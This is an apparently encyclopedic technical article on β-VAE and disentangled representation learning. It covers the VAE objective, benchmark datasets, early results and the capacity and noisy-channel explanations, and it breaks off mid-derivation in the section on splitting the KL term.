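# Human-interpretable visual concepts in unsupervised generative models: β-VAE and its successors

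## Learning visual factors from unlabelled images

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how a neural network can compress data into a short list of numbers, each tracking one distinct property of the data. Most of the research uses images. The network receives pictures without captions or labels and learns to reduce each one to a few dozen numbers or fewer and to redraw it from those numbers. Researchers then change the numbers one at a time and observe how the redrawn picture changes.

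Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) trained a β-VAE on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They encoded one photograph as a list of numbers, then varied one number from −3 to 3 while keeping the others fixed, and had the network generate an image at each step. Changing one number turned the person's head. Changing another altered the person's emotion, and changing a third altered the hair style.

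β-VAE learned to represent head rotation without using CelebA's labels. Its training objective measured only how closely the redrawn image matched the original and how economical the code was, and neither term refers to heads, hair or moods. When Higgins and colleagues trained a standard VAE on the same photographs, the number that turned the head also altered the emotion, the gender and the presence of glasses. Most of the research since has tried to establish what causes this difference and how far anyone can rely on it.

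### Factors, units and what "disentangled" means

A factor of variation is a property, such as position, size or lighting, that differs between the images of a dataset and helps determine what each image looks like. In *Representation Learning*, a review that set much of the field's vocabulary, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) explain why such factors are hard to infer from pixels. Light sources, object shapes and surface materials affect an image together, so no single pixel is enough to identify the lighting or the shape. For example, a shadow across an object can look like an edge that the object doesn't have.

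A latent unit is one coordinate of the compressed code. A latent traversal is a row of images made by changing one latent unit while the others stay fixed, such as a row in which a head gradually turns. In a disentangled representation, each latent unit responds to one factor of variation and hardly to the others. Higgins and colleagues use this definition and credit it to Bengio's review. A code whose units each mix several factors is entangled. The definition sets no threshold for how much a unit may respond to other factors, so people can disagree about whether a code is disentangled.

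Bengio and colleagues also distinguish disentangling from invariance, an older goal in pattern recognition. A system built to recognise people may benefit from features that ignore facial expression, but those features are useless for reading expressions. Bengio and colleagues recommend separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical, because designers often cannot know which properties a later task will need.

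Writers on the subject often run together three properties that can come apart:

- **Statistical independence** concerns the code alone. Two latent units are independent if, over the whole dataset, the value of one gives no information about the value of the other.
- **Alignment** concerns the match between the code and the process that produced the images. A unit is aligned if it follows one true factor.
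- **Recognisability** concerns the viewer. A unit is recognisable if a person who looks at its traversal can name what changes.

One of the units that Higgins and colleagues found in CelebA runs from an elderly man to a younger woman. The unit is recognisable because anyone can describe that change, but it fails on alignment because it combines age with gender. Alignment can also conflict with independence. Beards and gender are correlated in photographs of celebrities, so a code that recorded each accurately in its own unit would have two dependent units. Alignment doesn't guarantee recognisability either, since a computer simulation could generate images from parameters that have no names, and a code aligned with them would mean little to a viewer. Researchers who judge a traversal of photographs by eye are therefore testing recognisability, and they need separate evidence for alignment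 and independence.

### How a variational autoencoder works

The network that generated the turning head is a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. A VAE consists of two neural networks trained together, an encoder and a decoder.

The encoder takes an image x and outputs two numbers for each latent unit, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The code for an image is therefore a small cloud of possible values. To get one definite value z for a unit, the model draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and computes

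z = μ + σε.

Kingma and Welling chose this form so that ordinary gradient methods could train the encoder through the sampling step. All the randomness is in ε, which does not depend on the network, so z changes smoothly with μ and σ. They found that one random draw per image was enough when they trained on batches of 100 images.

The decoder takes the sampled values and outputs a probability distribution over images. For black-and-white pictures, it gives each pixel a probability y of being white.

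Training then maximises the following quantity, averaged over the images:

reconstruction term − KL term = E[ln p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The reconstruction term is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, averaged over the random draws. A white pixel to which the decoder gave probability 0.9 contributes ln 0.9, or about −0.11. A probability of 0.5, which favours neither black nor white, would contribute about −0.69. The total over all pixels approaches zero as the decoder's probabilities for the correct pixel values approach 1.

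In the KL term, q(z | x) is the encoder's cloud for this image, and p(z) is the prior, a standard Gaussian shared by all images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the cloud departs from the prior. Because the clouds stay near the prior, a user can draw values from a standard Gaussian, pass them to the decoder and expect a plausible new image.

Kingma and Welling also justify the two terms jointly, by showing that the difference between the terms is a lower bound on ln p(x), the log-probability of the image under the whole model. The bound holds because the gap between it and ln p(x) is a KL divergence, between the encoder's cloud and the ideal distribution of codes for that image, and KL divergences are never negative.

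The KL term has a simple formula. For one latent unit, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at a point z is

ln q(z) − ln p(z) = −ln σ − (z − μ)²/(2σ²) + z²/2.

Over the encoder's cloud, (z − μ)² averages σ² and z² averages μ² + σ². Putting those averages in gives

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

*KL Divergence Between Gaussians* (Muñoz and Ramele, 2026) gives the same calculation for any number of dimensions. In a standard VAE, each unit has its own noise, so the total is the sum of this expression over the units.

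If the encoder outputs μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 for an image, the unit's penalty is ½(1 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1), which is about 0.82 nats, or about 1.2 bits (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Of this, 0.5 comes from the displaced mean and 0.32 from the narrowness of the distribution. Greater precision increases the penalty, which rises to about 2.31 nats with the same mean and σ = 0.1.

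When μ = 0 and σ = 1, the formula gives ½(0 + 1 − 0 − 1) = 0, and the cloud coincides with the prior. If the encoder outputs these values for every image, the unit carries no information, and the decoder does best to ignore the noise it receives from it. This is very common in practice. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) reports that a trained VAE typically has some units shut down in this way and the rest held at high precision.

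The reconstruction and KL terms conflict. The decoder can distinguish two images only if their clouds overlap little, which requires means that are far apart or small standard deviations, and either one raises the KL term. A latent unit is therefore worth using only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than it raises the KL penalty. The β-VAE increases this penalty by multiplying the KL term by a number β, usually above 1.

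Kingma and Welling trained two VAEs with only two latent units each, one on handwritten digits and the other on the Frey Face dataset, a small set of images of a face. They decoded a regular grid of code values from each model into a map of images that showed what the codes contained. Higgins and colleagues later reported that the original VAE showed limited disentangling on these simple datasets, but that this ability did not carry over to more complex ones.

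### PCA, ICA and the problem of rotation

Statisticians were looking for hidden factors long before the VAE. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The resulting features are uncorrelated. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian sources and looks for a linear transformation that makes the resulting features independent. In their basic form, both methods produce features that are weighted sums of pixels. Bengio and colleagues doubted that a linear relation could describe how real factors produce real images. For example, scaling a fixed pattern of pixels and adding it to an image cannot reproduce the movement of a white square across a black background.

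A neural network removes the restriction to weighted sums. It does not remove a second difficulty, which two factors are enough to show. Let a be the angle of a head and s the brightness of the skin, and suppose that over the dataset both are independent standard Gaussians. The ideal code has one latent unit equal to a and another equal to s. Now rotate this code by 45 degrees:

u = 0.71a + 0.71s

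v = −0.71a + 0.71s

No information is lost, because a decoder can recover the factors as a = 0.71u − 0.71v and s = 0.71u + 0.71v and draw exactly the same images as before. But neither unit has a meaning that a person would want to name. Increasing u with v fixed turns the head and brightens the skin, while increasing v with u fixed brightens the skin and turns the head the other way.

Independence does not distinguish the two codes, since u and v are also independent standard Gaussians. PCA cannot distinguish them either, because every direction in this example has the same variance. ICA could find the right axes if the factors were non-Gaussian, which is why it assumes that they are. Higgins and colleagues warn more generally that PCA and ICA can produce independent units that may not line up with the factors that generated the data.

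Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the point with three factors (head angle, skin brightness and hair length), then extend it to the VAE. If the prior is the same in every direction, as a standard Gaussian is, then rotating the code and letting the decoder undo the rotation leaves the idealised training objective unchanged. By that reasoning, a VAE should be as likely to learn u and v as a and s. A 2019 theorem established this as a formal impossibility result. In practice, VAEs add separate noise to each latent unit, which the idealised objective leaves out, and Rolínek and colleagues attribute the observed alignment to this noise.

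### Datasets with known factors

To test whether a code is aligned, researchers need images whose true factors they know. The most widely used set is dSprites, which Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, released as what they called a unit test of disentanglement, borrowing the programmers' term for a small check of a single function. Each image is a black-and-white square of 64 by 64 pixels that shows one shape. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart, and it takes one of 6 scales, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. The set contains every combination exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. (The documentation lists colour as a sixth factor, but the colour is always white.)

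Every combination of the five factors occurs once in dSprites, so the factors are perfectly independent. For example, a heart is as likely as an ellipse to be in the top left corner. This is almost never true of collections of photographs, so a method that looks for independent factors has an advantage on dSprites that it may not have on other datasets.

Four other datasets recur in the literature:

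- Shapes3D, by Burgess and Kim (2018), in *3D Shapes Dataset*, has 480,000 coloured images of a solid object in a room, with 10 floor hues, 10 wall hues, 10 object hues, 8 scales, 4 shapes and 15 orientations in every combination.
- Cars3D has 17,568 computer renderings of cars, for which *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (2024) lists three factors: elevation (how high the viewpoint is), azimuth (the direction from which the viewer sees the car) and the type of car.
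- SmallNORB, by Huang and LeCun (2005), in *THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0*, consists of photographs of 50 toys in five categories, under 6 lighting conditions and from 9 elevations and 18 azimuths.
- CelebA, which MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* page documents, has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes.

Unlike the other datasets, CelebA has no record of the factors that produced its images. Its attributes only describe the finished photographs. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) concludes that CelebA permits only qualitative evaluation. The most striking traversals in this field come from this dataset, so no one can fully check them.

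### Attempts before 2016

The aim predates the VAE by two decades. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed predictability minimisation, which trains each unit of a code to be as hard as possible to predict from the others. The method directly encourages the units to be independent and needs no labels. In 2000 Joshua Tenenbaum and William Freeman used bilinear models, in which two groups of variables multiply each other, to separate style from content in faces and speech.

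*Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (Desjardins, Courville and Bengio, 2012) used the multiplicative idea in a Boltzmann machine, an early kind of generative neural network. Its running example was a face, where identity can dominate the pixels even when the task is to recognise the expression. Higgins and colleagues later judged that the purely unsupervised attempts, from Schmidhuber onwards, had not scaled well.

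Other groups got further by giving the network some help. *Deep Visual Analogy-Making* (Reed, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) trained a network on sets of three images. The network had to draw the third image by combining some units from the code of the first with the remaining units from the code of the second, and the researchers specified which units came from which image. On renderings of 3D cars, the units reserved for identity could be used to tell cars apart almost perfectly, but they were no better than chance for telling whether two cars had the same pose. The pose units, however, still carried a good deal of information about identity.

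In the same year Tejas Kulkarni and colleagues published the Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network (DC-IGN), a form of VAE whose encoder separates factors such as azimuth, elevation and lighting. It handled images of chairs and faces that the standard VAE could not, but it was semi-supervised, as its training relied on information about the factors it was meant to separate. On the chair images it learned azimuth, which was labelled, but by design it could not discover unlabelled factors such as chair width and leg style.

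## The first β-VAE results, 2016–2017

The methods that separated factors best in 2015 needed some information about those factors in advance. In 2016, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to remove that need. In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, they trained VAEs on unlabelled images and adjusted the weight on the KL term. In a 2017 conference paper, Higgins and colleagues named the method β-VAE, added pictures of faces and compared the method with its rivals.

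### Conditions borrowed from infant vision

The 2016 work started from an analogy with the ventral visual stream, the brain pathway that supports object recognition. Infants learn basic visual concepts in their first months although nobody labels what they see. Higgins and colleagues proposed that a network would learn similar concepts if it received similar input under similar constraints.

Two of the constraints came from the neuroscientist Horace Barlow. In 1961 he argued that a main function of the sensory brain is to reduce redundancy, the difference between the most information a channel could carry and the information it does carry. He and his colleagues later argued that finding statistically independent components in the input helps do this.

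The third condition was continuity in the input. Babies under about three months cannot focus beyond 8 to 10 inches, so they mostly see nearby objects moving and turning smoothly against a blurred background. Successive views differ only slightly, and the images most similar to a given view, pixel by pixel, usually show the same object. Higgins and colleagues expected this continuity to matter for a network learning without labels, because a few scattered images don't show which of them belong to the same gradual change.

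The analogy was a reason to try the method, not evidence that it resembles the brain. Higgins and colleagues did not compare their networks with recordings from neurons, and they left the analogy out of the 2017 paper.

### Deriving β from a limit on the code

Higgins and colleagues expressed the first two conditions as a single limit. The network should reconstruct the images as well as it can while its codes stay within a fixed distance of the prior:

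maximise E[ln p(x | z)] subject to KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) < ε.

Here ε is the largest KL divergence the designer allows. A small ε limits how much information the code can carry about an image. Because the coordinates of the prior are independent, the limit also favours independent latent units.

The usual way to handle such a limit is to charge the network for approaching it. Mathematicians call the price a multiplier. With β as the multiplier, the quantity to maximise becomes

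E[ln p(x | z)] − β(KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − ε).

For a given β, the product βε is a constant that training cannot change. Dropping it leaves the β-VAE objective:

E[ln p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

A β-VAE with β = 1 is a standard VAE. Setting β to 0 removes the penalty, so the loss no longer limits how detailed the network's codes can be.

In their 2017 paper, Higgins and colleagues showed that, at the optimum, β is the rate at which the best achievable reconstruction term rises as ε, the limit on the KL term, increases. With β = 4, adding one nat to the KL term improves the objective only if the reconstruction term rises by more than four nats. A latent unit with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 has a KL term of about 0.82 nats, so using it improves the objective only if it raises the reconstruction term by more than about 3.3 nats.

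People choose β, which sets ε indirectly, although in theory a designer would choose ε and solve for β. Higgins and colleagues could not give a formula for the best β because it depends on the dataset and the network.

This derivation does not solve the problem of rotation or explain why the units should match factors that people recognise. Higgins and colleagues wrote that alignment with intuitive factors was not guaranteed, although they found it very common in experiments. They also limited their aim to factors that vary independently, and accepted that dependent factors could remain mixed in other units.

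### Five active units on dSprites

The main test used the images of shapes that later became dSprites. The network had ten latent units, twice the number of factors. Higgins and colleagues trained it with β = 4 and plotted the mean value of each unit against position, scale and rotation, averaging over the other factors.

One unit followed horizontal position, another vertical position and a third scale. Two more responded to rotation. The remaining five stayed at the prior and carried no information. No unit specialised in shape, which has only three discrete values. The 2016 paper had left discrete factors to future work.

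The two rotation units behaved roughly like the sine and cosine of the angle. Two units are useful because an angle is circular. A single number would have to jump somewhere between two nearly identical images, but a sine and cosine together can change smoothly around the whole circle. The response also depended on the shape's symmetry. It repeated once per full turn for the heart, twice for the ellipse and four times for the square, which looks the same after a quarter turn. The same value of a rotation unit can therefore correspond to different angles for different shapes.

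This result fits the usual definition of disentanglement only loosely. Each rotation unit responds mainly to one factor, but neither encodes all of it, and changing one unit alone cannot rotate a shape smoothly through a full turn. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, found the same difficulty with colour. They trained a β-VAE on images of an object that varied in hue and size. Varying the unit most closely associated with hue covered only part of the colour circle, and the part depended on the starting image. They also retrained a β-VAE on dSprites and obtained high overall scores. But when they tested orientation and scale as a pair, they found only one active unit, so orientation had no unit of its own.

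The standard VAE (β = 1) did worse than the β-VAE on the original test. One of its units encoded only rotation, and each of the others encoded at least two factors.

### The published scores

Higgins and colleagues devised a score to compare methods quantitatively, based on the accuracy of a simple linear classifier. In the 2017 version, the classifier receives the differences between the codes of paired images and predicts which factor the images in each pair share. Random guessing among the four factors would score 25%.

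The researchers also trained linear classifiers to predict each factor's value from the code, such as which of the 32 horizontal positions the shape occupies. Random guessing would average about 12% accuracy over the five factors.

| Representation of dSprites images | Disentanglement score (%) | Average accuracy in reading factor values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True factors | 100 | – |
| DC-IGN (semi-supervised) | 99.3 | 40.03 |
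| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.23 | 43.04 |
| PCA, first ten components | 84.9 | 41.25 |
| InfoGAN | 73.5 | 28.60 |
| Standard VAE, β = 1 | 61.58 | 21.77 |
| Raw pixels | 45.75 | – |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14 | 20.39 |
| ICA | 42.03 | 30.54 |

Xi Chen and colleagues published InfoGAN in 2016. It is an unsupervised image generator, though not a VAE, and it learns to produce images from which some of its random inputs can be recovered. The β-VAE clearly outscored InfoGAN and matched the semi-supervised DC-IGN. The 38-point gap between the β-VAE and the standard VAE is the paper's strongest numerical evidence that β matters, because the two networks had the same architecture.

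PCA's second place among the unsupervised methods is more surprising. Its ten components captured 60.8% of the variance in the pixels. A linear classifier read position from them with about 60% accuracy on each axis, against about 50% from the β-VAE's code, but its accuracy for rotation was only 6%, against 20%. Averaged over all factors, PCA came within two points of the β-VAE. Because a linear classifier can combine several units, this second test measures how easily the information can be read out. Higgins and colleagues noted that it does not measure disentanglement directly. The ICA figures come from a weaker trial, because the group lacked the memory to run ICA on the whole dataset and instead averaged scores from parts of it.

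According to the appendices, Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model from different random starting points, scored each copy three times, and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores. They said this was to control for a few runs that had diverged, but the rule removes fifteen scores however many runs diverge. They applied it to every method, not only the β-VAE. Still, the β-VAE's 99.23% reflects only the better half of its scores, so a user should not expect that result from one training run.

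The disentanglement score left out shape, the factor for which the β-VAE had no separate unit. A perfect score can be misleading even for the remaining four factors. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) trained a β-VAE that scored 100% on those four although its code did not represent rotation.

### Faces and chairs

For more realistic images, Higgins and colleagues had to rely on latent traversals. They used 32 latent units for all three datasets below.

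On CelebA, with β = 250, the β-VAE learned units for skin colour and image saturation as well as head rotation, emotion and hair style. In the standard VAE, the unit for emotion also changed hair style, skin colour and identity, and the unit for a fringe also changed baldness and head size. The β-VAE also failed to separate some properties cleanly, such as sunglasses, for which InfoGAN had found a variable.

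On a dataset of rendered 3D chairs, a single β-VAE with β = 5 separated the chair's rotation, its width and the style of its legs. The standard VAE mixed width with the other two. InfoGAN's one continuous variable captured either rotation or width, and the model never learned leg style. The β-VAE also generated an armchair on the round base of an office chair, a combination absent from the dataset, so it did more than store and retrieve training images.

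The β-VAE's advantage was smallest on rendered 3D faces, with β = 20. Every model, including the standard VAE, separated lighting from the height of the viewpoint. The β-VAE rotated the heads horizontally, smoothly and through a wider range of angles than the other models, while the standard VAE and DC-IGN had trouble filling in the angles between views. Higgins and colleagues took the standard VAE's fair performance as a sign that disentanglement comes in degrees and that raising β can increase it.

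The comparisons on chairs and faces were less controlled than the one on dSprites. Higgins and colleagues reprinted pictures from the InfoGAN and DC-IGN papers beside their own traversals, but the models differed in architecture and in how far the researchers varied each unit. The main figures show selected units, although the appendix shows every informative unit of the chair and CelebA models for many starting images. No one scored the traversals, so the claim that a unit changes only hair style, for example, is based on how the images look.

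### Too little and too much β

Higgins and colleagues found that the disentanglement score rose and then fell as β increased. At low β, the code has spare capacity, so the network is under little pressure to organise it efficiently. At high β, the code can carry fewer separate quantities than there are factors, so the network compresses several factors into the same unit. Networks with more latent units needed a higher β. The group compared settings using a normalised value, βM/N, where M is the number of latent units and N is the number of pixel values in an image.

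A later paper, *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (Vu, Wan and Wei, 2026), gives a more drastic explanation for the decline at high β. Vu and colleagues trained networks with eight values of β from 1 to 256 on dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm. On all three datasets, two other disentanglement scores peaked at intermediate β and then fell. Vu and colleagues attribute the fall to the code losing information about the image as β grows, until none is left for a score to measure.

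They proved this for a linear version of the model, in which the code loses all its information for any β above 1. Real networks evidently do not lose it so abruptly, since the dSprites network worked well at β = 4. One difference is that the linear model's decoder can adjust its own noise and so account for the variation in the data without any code, while the dSprites decoder had no adjustable noise. The proof shows one way the scores can fail, but it can't be used to predict the β at which this will happen in a deep network.

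Raising β also blurs reconstructions. A restricted code first loses fine detail and any factor that changes only a few pixels, because encoding them would improve the reconstruction by less than it would add to the penalty. Higgins and colleagues found that the sharpest reconstructions often came from entangled codes, so reconstruction quality was a poor guide for choosing a model. In 2016 they suggested that others might have overlooked the VAE's ability to disentangle because they chose models this way. Kim and Mnih later traced the blurring to a part of the KL term that measures how much information the code carries about the image, which β penalises along with dependence between the units.

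A higher β could improve newly generated images, as opposed to reconstructions. When Higgins and colleagues drew random codes from the prior, the standard VAE turned some of them into unrealistic shapes, but the β-VAE with β = 4 did not.

#### What a value of β means

In 2017, Higgins and colleagues wrote that good disentanglement generally requires β above 1. Their earlier results are hard to reconcile with this. In 2016 they reported disentangled units at β = 1 for rendered 3D shapes, a collection of chairs and a first-person maze game, where separate units tracked the light, forward and backward movement, turning and the score on the screen. But in 2017 they reported that a VAE with β = 1 always learned an entangled code for the same chairs.

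The two chair models differed in more than their date. The first had ten latent units and a decoder with Gaussian noise on each pixel, while the second had 32 units and treated pixels as black or white with some probability. The type of decoder matters because, with Gaussian noise of fixed variance s², the objective is, apart from a constant,

−(squared error)/(2s²) − β KL.

Dividing by β does not change which network is best, and it gives

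−(squared error)/(2βs²) − KL.

This is the objective of a standard VAE whose assumed noise variance is βs². *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) makes the same substitution. It reports that the latent code of a convolutional β-VAE stopped carrying information about the input above β ≈ 22, less than a tenth of the value that worked on CelebA.

The CelebA model used a Gaussian decoder, so setting β = 250 amounts to training a standard VAE that assumes pixel noise with a standard deviation about 16 times as large. The two sets of celebrity faces do differ, but they show the same kind of model under two assumptions about noise. Without knowing the noise level, readers also can't tell whether 250 is a stronger constraint than the 4 used on dSprites. Normalising by the number of latent units and pixels changes the two values to about 0.65 and 0.01, but doesn't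 account for the noise level.

Later measurements confirm that no single rule about β holds across datasets. In *L-VAE*, Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025) trained β-VAEs on four image datasets with many combinations of settings. On dSprites and on Falcor3D, a set of rendered indoor scenes, raising β from 1 to 2 improved the disentanglement score and worsened the reconstructions, as in the original work. On MPI3D, lower values of β, including some below 1, tended to be better on both measures. On the rendered Isaac3D images, the disentanglement score also fell as β rose. The learning rate and batch size affected the results as well.

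#### Choosing a model with labels or by eye

The best β has to be found by trial, and Higgins and colleagues proposed two ways to judge the trials. If at least a small part of the data has labels, the researcher can calculate the disentanglement score for each β and keep the β that scores highest. Otherwise, the researcher can look at the traversals and choose the β that gives the cleanest ones. On dSprites, the two methods led to nearly the same value.

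Either procedure uses human knowledge of the factors to choose among trained networks, so the selection was not unsupervised, even though the training objective used no labels. This matters most for the face images, where a person who picks β by looking for recognisable changes will tend to choose a model that has them. Selection can make a unit for hair style, for example, look more typical of the method than it is, though it cannot create a unit that no network has learned.

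### How the training images vary

Higgins and colleagues had built their shapes dataset to satisfy the third condition from infant vision, choosing the steps between neighbouring positions, scales and angles so that successive images differed by as few pixels as possible. To test whether this mattered, they retrained the β = 4 network on subsets with increasingly wide gaps between factor values. They measured the gaps by the number of pixels that differed between successive images, relative to the size of the object.

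The disentanglement score dropped as the gaps widened, even after further tuning. The smaller number of images could not explain the whole drop, because the same network succeeded on a subset that had about 55% of the images but kept the small steps. Noise at test time did less harm. The score declined only slowly when the group corrupted up to 10% of the pixels, although the objects cover only 2% to 7% of an image.

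*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (Michlo, Klein and James, 2022) offers an explanation. A VAE adds noise to its codes, so it sometimes confuses images with similar codes. These mistakes harm the reconstructions least when the images also have similar pixels, so the network learns to give such images similar codes. In the standard test sets, the pixel distance between images happens to grow with their difference in position, size or colour. Michlo and colleagues built a dataset in which every step along a factor changed the pixels by the same amount, and VAE-based methods failed to disentangle it. The methods succeeded again with a reconstruction loss that was sensitive to the factors. The success on dSprites therefore depended partly on how its makers drew the images, as well as on β.

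Another experiment in the 2016 paper tested what happens when visible parts do not vary independently. Its images showed an "amoeba" with four arms, from an unpublished dataset that other researchers had made for experiments on human learning. The lengths of the arms were coupled in pairs. In one pair, one arm grew steadily with an underlying factor while the other grew with the square of that factor. The images included each arm at every length but left out certain combinations, such as a long third arm with a short fourth one.

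Higgins and colleagues trained a VAE with ten latent units and β = 16.38 on these images. One unit controlled the first pair of arms, another controlled the second pair, and a third switched between two halves of the second pair's range. The remaining seven carried no information. The network had learned what varied together in the data, although a person shown a single image would probably count four arms. The unit in the CelebA model that turns an elderly man into a younger woman may have a similar origin, if age and gender are correlated in those photographs, but the amoeba experiment cannot establish that.

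### New combinations and the claim of "objectness"

If a network represents size and shape separately, it should handle new combinations of familiar sizes and shapes. Higgins and colleagues tested this on the 55% subset of the shapes dataset, which included every value of every factor but omitted some combinations. For instance, the network was trained on squares and on small shapes, but never on a small square at any position or angle.

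They then calculated the disentanglement score on the omitted combinations only. The network with β = 4 still did well, and a network with β = 0 did much worse. The test supports only a limited kind of generalisation, since every individual value had appeared in training and the score used only the encoder, so the network did not have to draw a small square. The comparison also gives little evidence about the effect of raising β above 1, because the β = 0 network had no KL penalty and was a weaker baseline than a standard VAE (β = 1).

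The most ambitious claim in the 2016 paper was that such networks learn a basic concept of "objectness", meaning that they can infer an object's position and size without identifying the object. To test this, Higgins and colleagues made a second set of images with a mushroom, a rectangle and a triangle, varied in the same four ways as the original shapes. They used a linear map to connect the encoder of a network trained on hearts, ellipses and squares to the decoder of another network trained on the new shapes. They fitted the map on half of the new images to translate the first network's codes into the second's.

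They ran the remaining new images through the combined system. With β = 4, it reproduced the location, size and rotation of the new objects well but sometimes confused their identities. Its average error, in normalised differing pixels, was 0.42, compared with 0.93 for a system built the same way from networks with β = 0.

The result shows that the encoder's codes for position, size and rotation remained usable for shapes it had never seen, and that a linear map was enough to translate them. It also depended on a decoder that had already learned to draw mushrooms and triangles, and on fitting the map to examples of those shapes. Every image contained exactly one white shape on a black background, so the experiment did not test whether the network could pick an object out of a scene or tell two objects apart. Those abilities are a large part of what people ordinarily mean by recognising something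 as an object.

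## Explaining the bottleneck and isolating independence, 2018

Raising β separated factors in the first experiments, but β-VAE's derivation didn't explain why. Two explanations followed in 2018. Researchers at DeepMind, including several who had worked on the original β-VAE, argued that limited capacity forces a network to arrange its codes by visual similarity and to encode factors in order of their effect on the pixels. Others attributed the separation to the part of the KL term that makes latent units independent, and built models that increase the penalty on that part alone.

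### Latent units as noisy channels

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each latent unit as a noisy communication channel. The encoder sends a mean μ, the sampling step adds noise with standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives the sum. The average KL term is an upper limit on how much information about an image can reach the decoder.

A high β lowers this limit and makes the clouds of different images overlap, so the decoder confuses images more often. If it mistakes a square for the same square one pixel to the left, it gets few pixels wrong, but if it mistakes the square for a heart in the opposite corner, it gets nearly every pixel of both shapes wrong. If some overlap is unavoidable, the network keeps reconstruction error lowest by giving similar codes to images with similar pixels.

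Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, also concluded that β mainly controls how much the codes of different images overlap. They proved that with Gaussian codes, raising β is equivalent, apart from a change of scale, to training a standard VAE with an added reward for noisier codes. Neighbouring codes can stand for unrelated images, as in a lookup table, when there is too little overlap, and the code carries little information about the image when there is too much.

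Burgess and colleagues illustrated the effect with images of a blurred blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. A network with β = 1 spread these two factors over four latent units, while a network with β = 150 used two. In the β = 1 network, a small change to a unit usually moved the blob slightly, but at certain values the blob jumped. Images near these values were often poor and sometimes contained two blobs. The β = 150 network moved the blob smoothly throughout. They compared only one network at each setting, so the comparison can't show how often either outcome occurs.

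### Why factors might get separate units

Rotating a code leaves the distances between images unchanged, so keeping similar images together does not solve the problem of rotation, as Burgess and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore added a hypothesis about how much each factor contributes to the reconstruction. On dSprites, an error of a few pixels in position ruins the reconstruction, so a network with very little capacity should encode only position. As capacity grows, further precision in position improves the reconstruction less, until encoding scale improves it more.

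Scale then needs a different level of precision from position. The encoder sets precision through the noise, and each unit has its own noise, so the network can give two factors different precision only by placing them in different units. (A 2019 proof examined this role of the noise more rigorously.)

To test the order in which factors appear, Burgess and colleagues used a simplified model without an image encoder. They supplied the true factors of each dSprites image, gave each factor an adjustable scale and noise level, and trained a decoder to draw the image. During training they raised the permitted KL term from 0.5 to 25 nats. The reconstructions gained detail in stages:

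| Capacity (nats) | Newly reconstructed factor |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | Position |
| 7.3 | Scale |
| 15.4 | Shape |
| 23.8 | Rotation |

Below about 5 nats, the model divided its capacity equally between horizontal and vertical position. At 3.1 nats, a code can distinguish only about 22 equally likely positions, and dSprites has 1,024, so the reconstructions were blurred.

The experiment supports the predicted order, but every factor had its own channel from the start, so it could not test whether a network would separate the factors itself. Michlo and colleagues later obtained the same order directly from the images. They measured the average squared pixel difference between two dSprites images that differ in one factor, and found about 0.058 for horizontal position, 0.057 for vertical position, 0.025 for scale, 0.022 for shape and 0.017 for rotation. The values for the two positions are nearly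 equal. If both positions should therefore be encoded with the same precision, differences in precision cannot explain why a network would use horizontal and vertical axes rather than diagonal ones.

### Raising the capacity gradually

Burgess and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, which *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) calls AnnealedVAE. It maximises

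E[ln p(x | z)] − γ |KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − C|,

where C is a target for the KL term and γ is the penalty for missing it. With γ = 1,000, the value they used, missing the target by 0.1 nats costs 100 nats, so the KL term stays close to C. The designer now chooses the amount of capacity directly, as in the constraint from which Higgins and colleagues had derived β. Unlike that constraint, the new objective also penalises the network for using too little.

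On dSprites, the group raised the capacity C steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps; on CelebA, they raised it to 50. The network should encode position first, then add other factors in unused units without disturbing what it has already learned. By the end, the capacity is large enough that the reconstructions need not be blurred.

On a coloured version of dSprites, the trained network had separate units for position, size, shape and rotation, and three more for colour. Its reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. On rendered chairs, single units changed features such as size, leg style and viewing angle, although Burgess and colleagues noted that nobody knows exactly which units a disentangled code for chairs should have. They showed latent traversals but no disentanglement scores, so their evidence doesn't establish how reliably the method works.

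### Splitting the KL term

Identifying one of the 737,280 dSprites images takes at most ln 737,280, or about 13.5 nats. The KL term in the capacity experiment nevertheless reached 23.8 nats, so it must measure something besides information about the image.

To find what else it measures, let q(z) be the aggregate posterior, the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. For any image x and code z,

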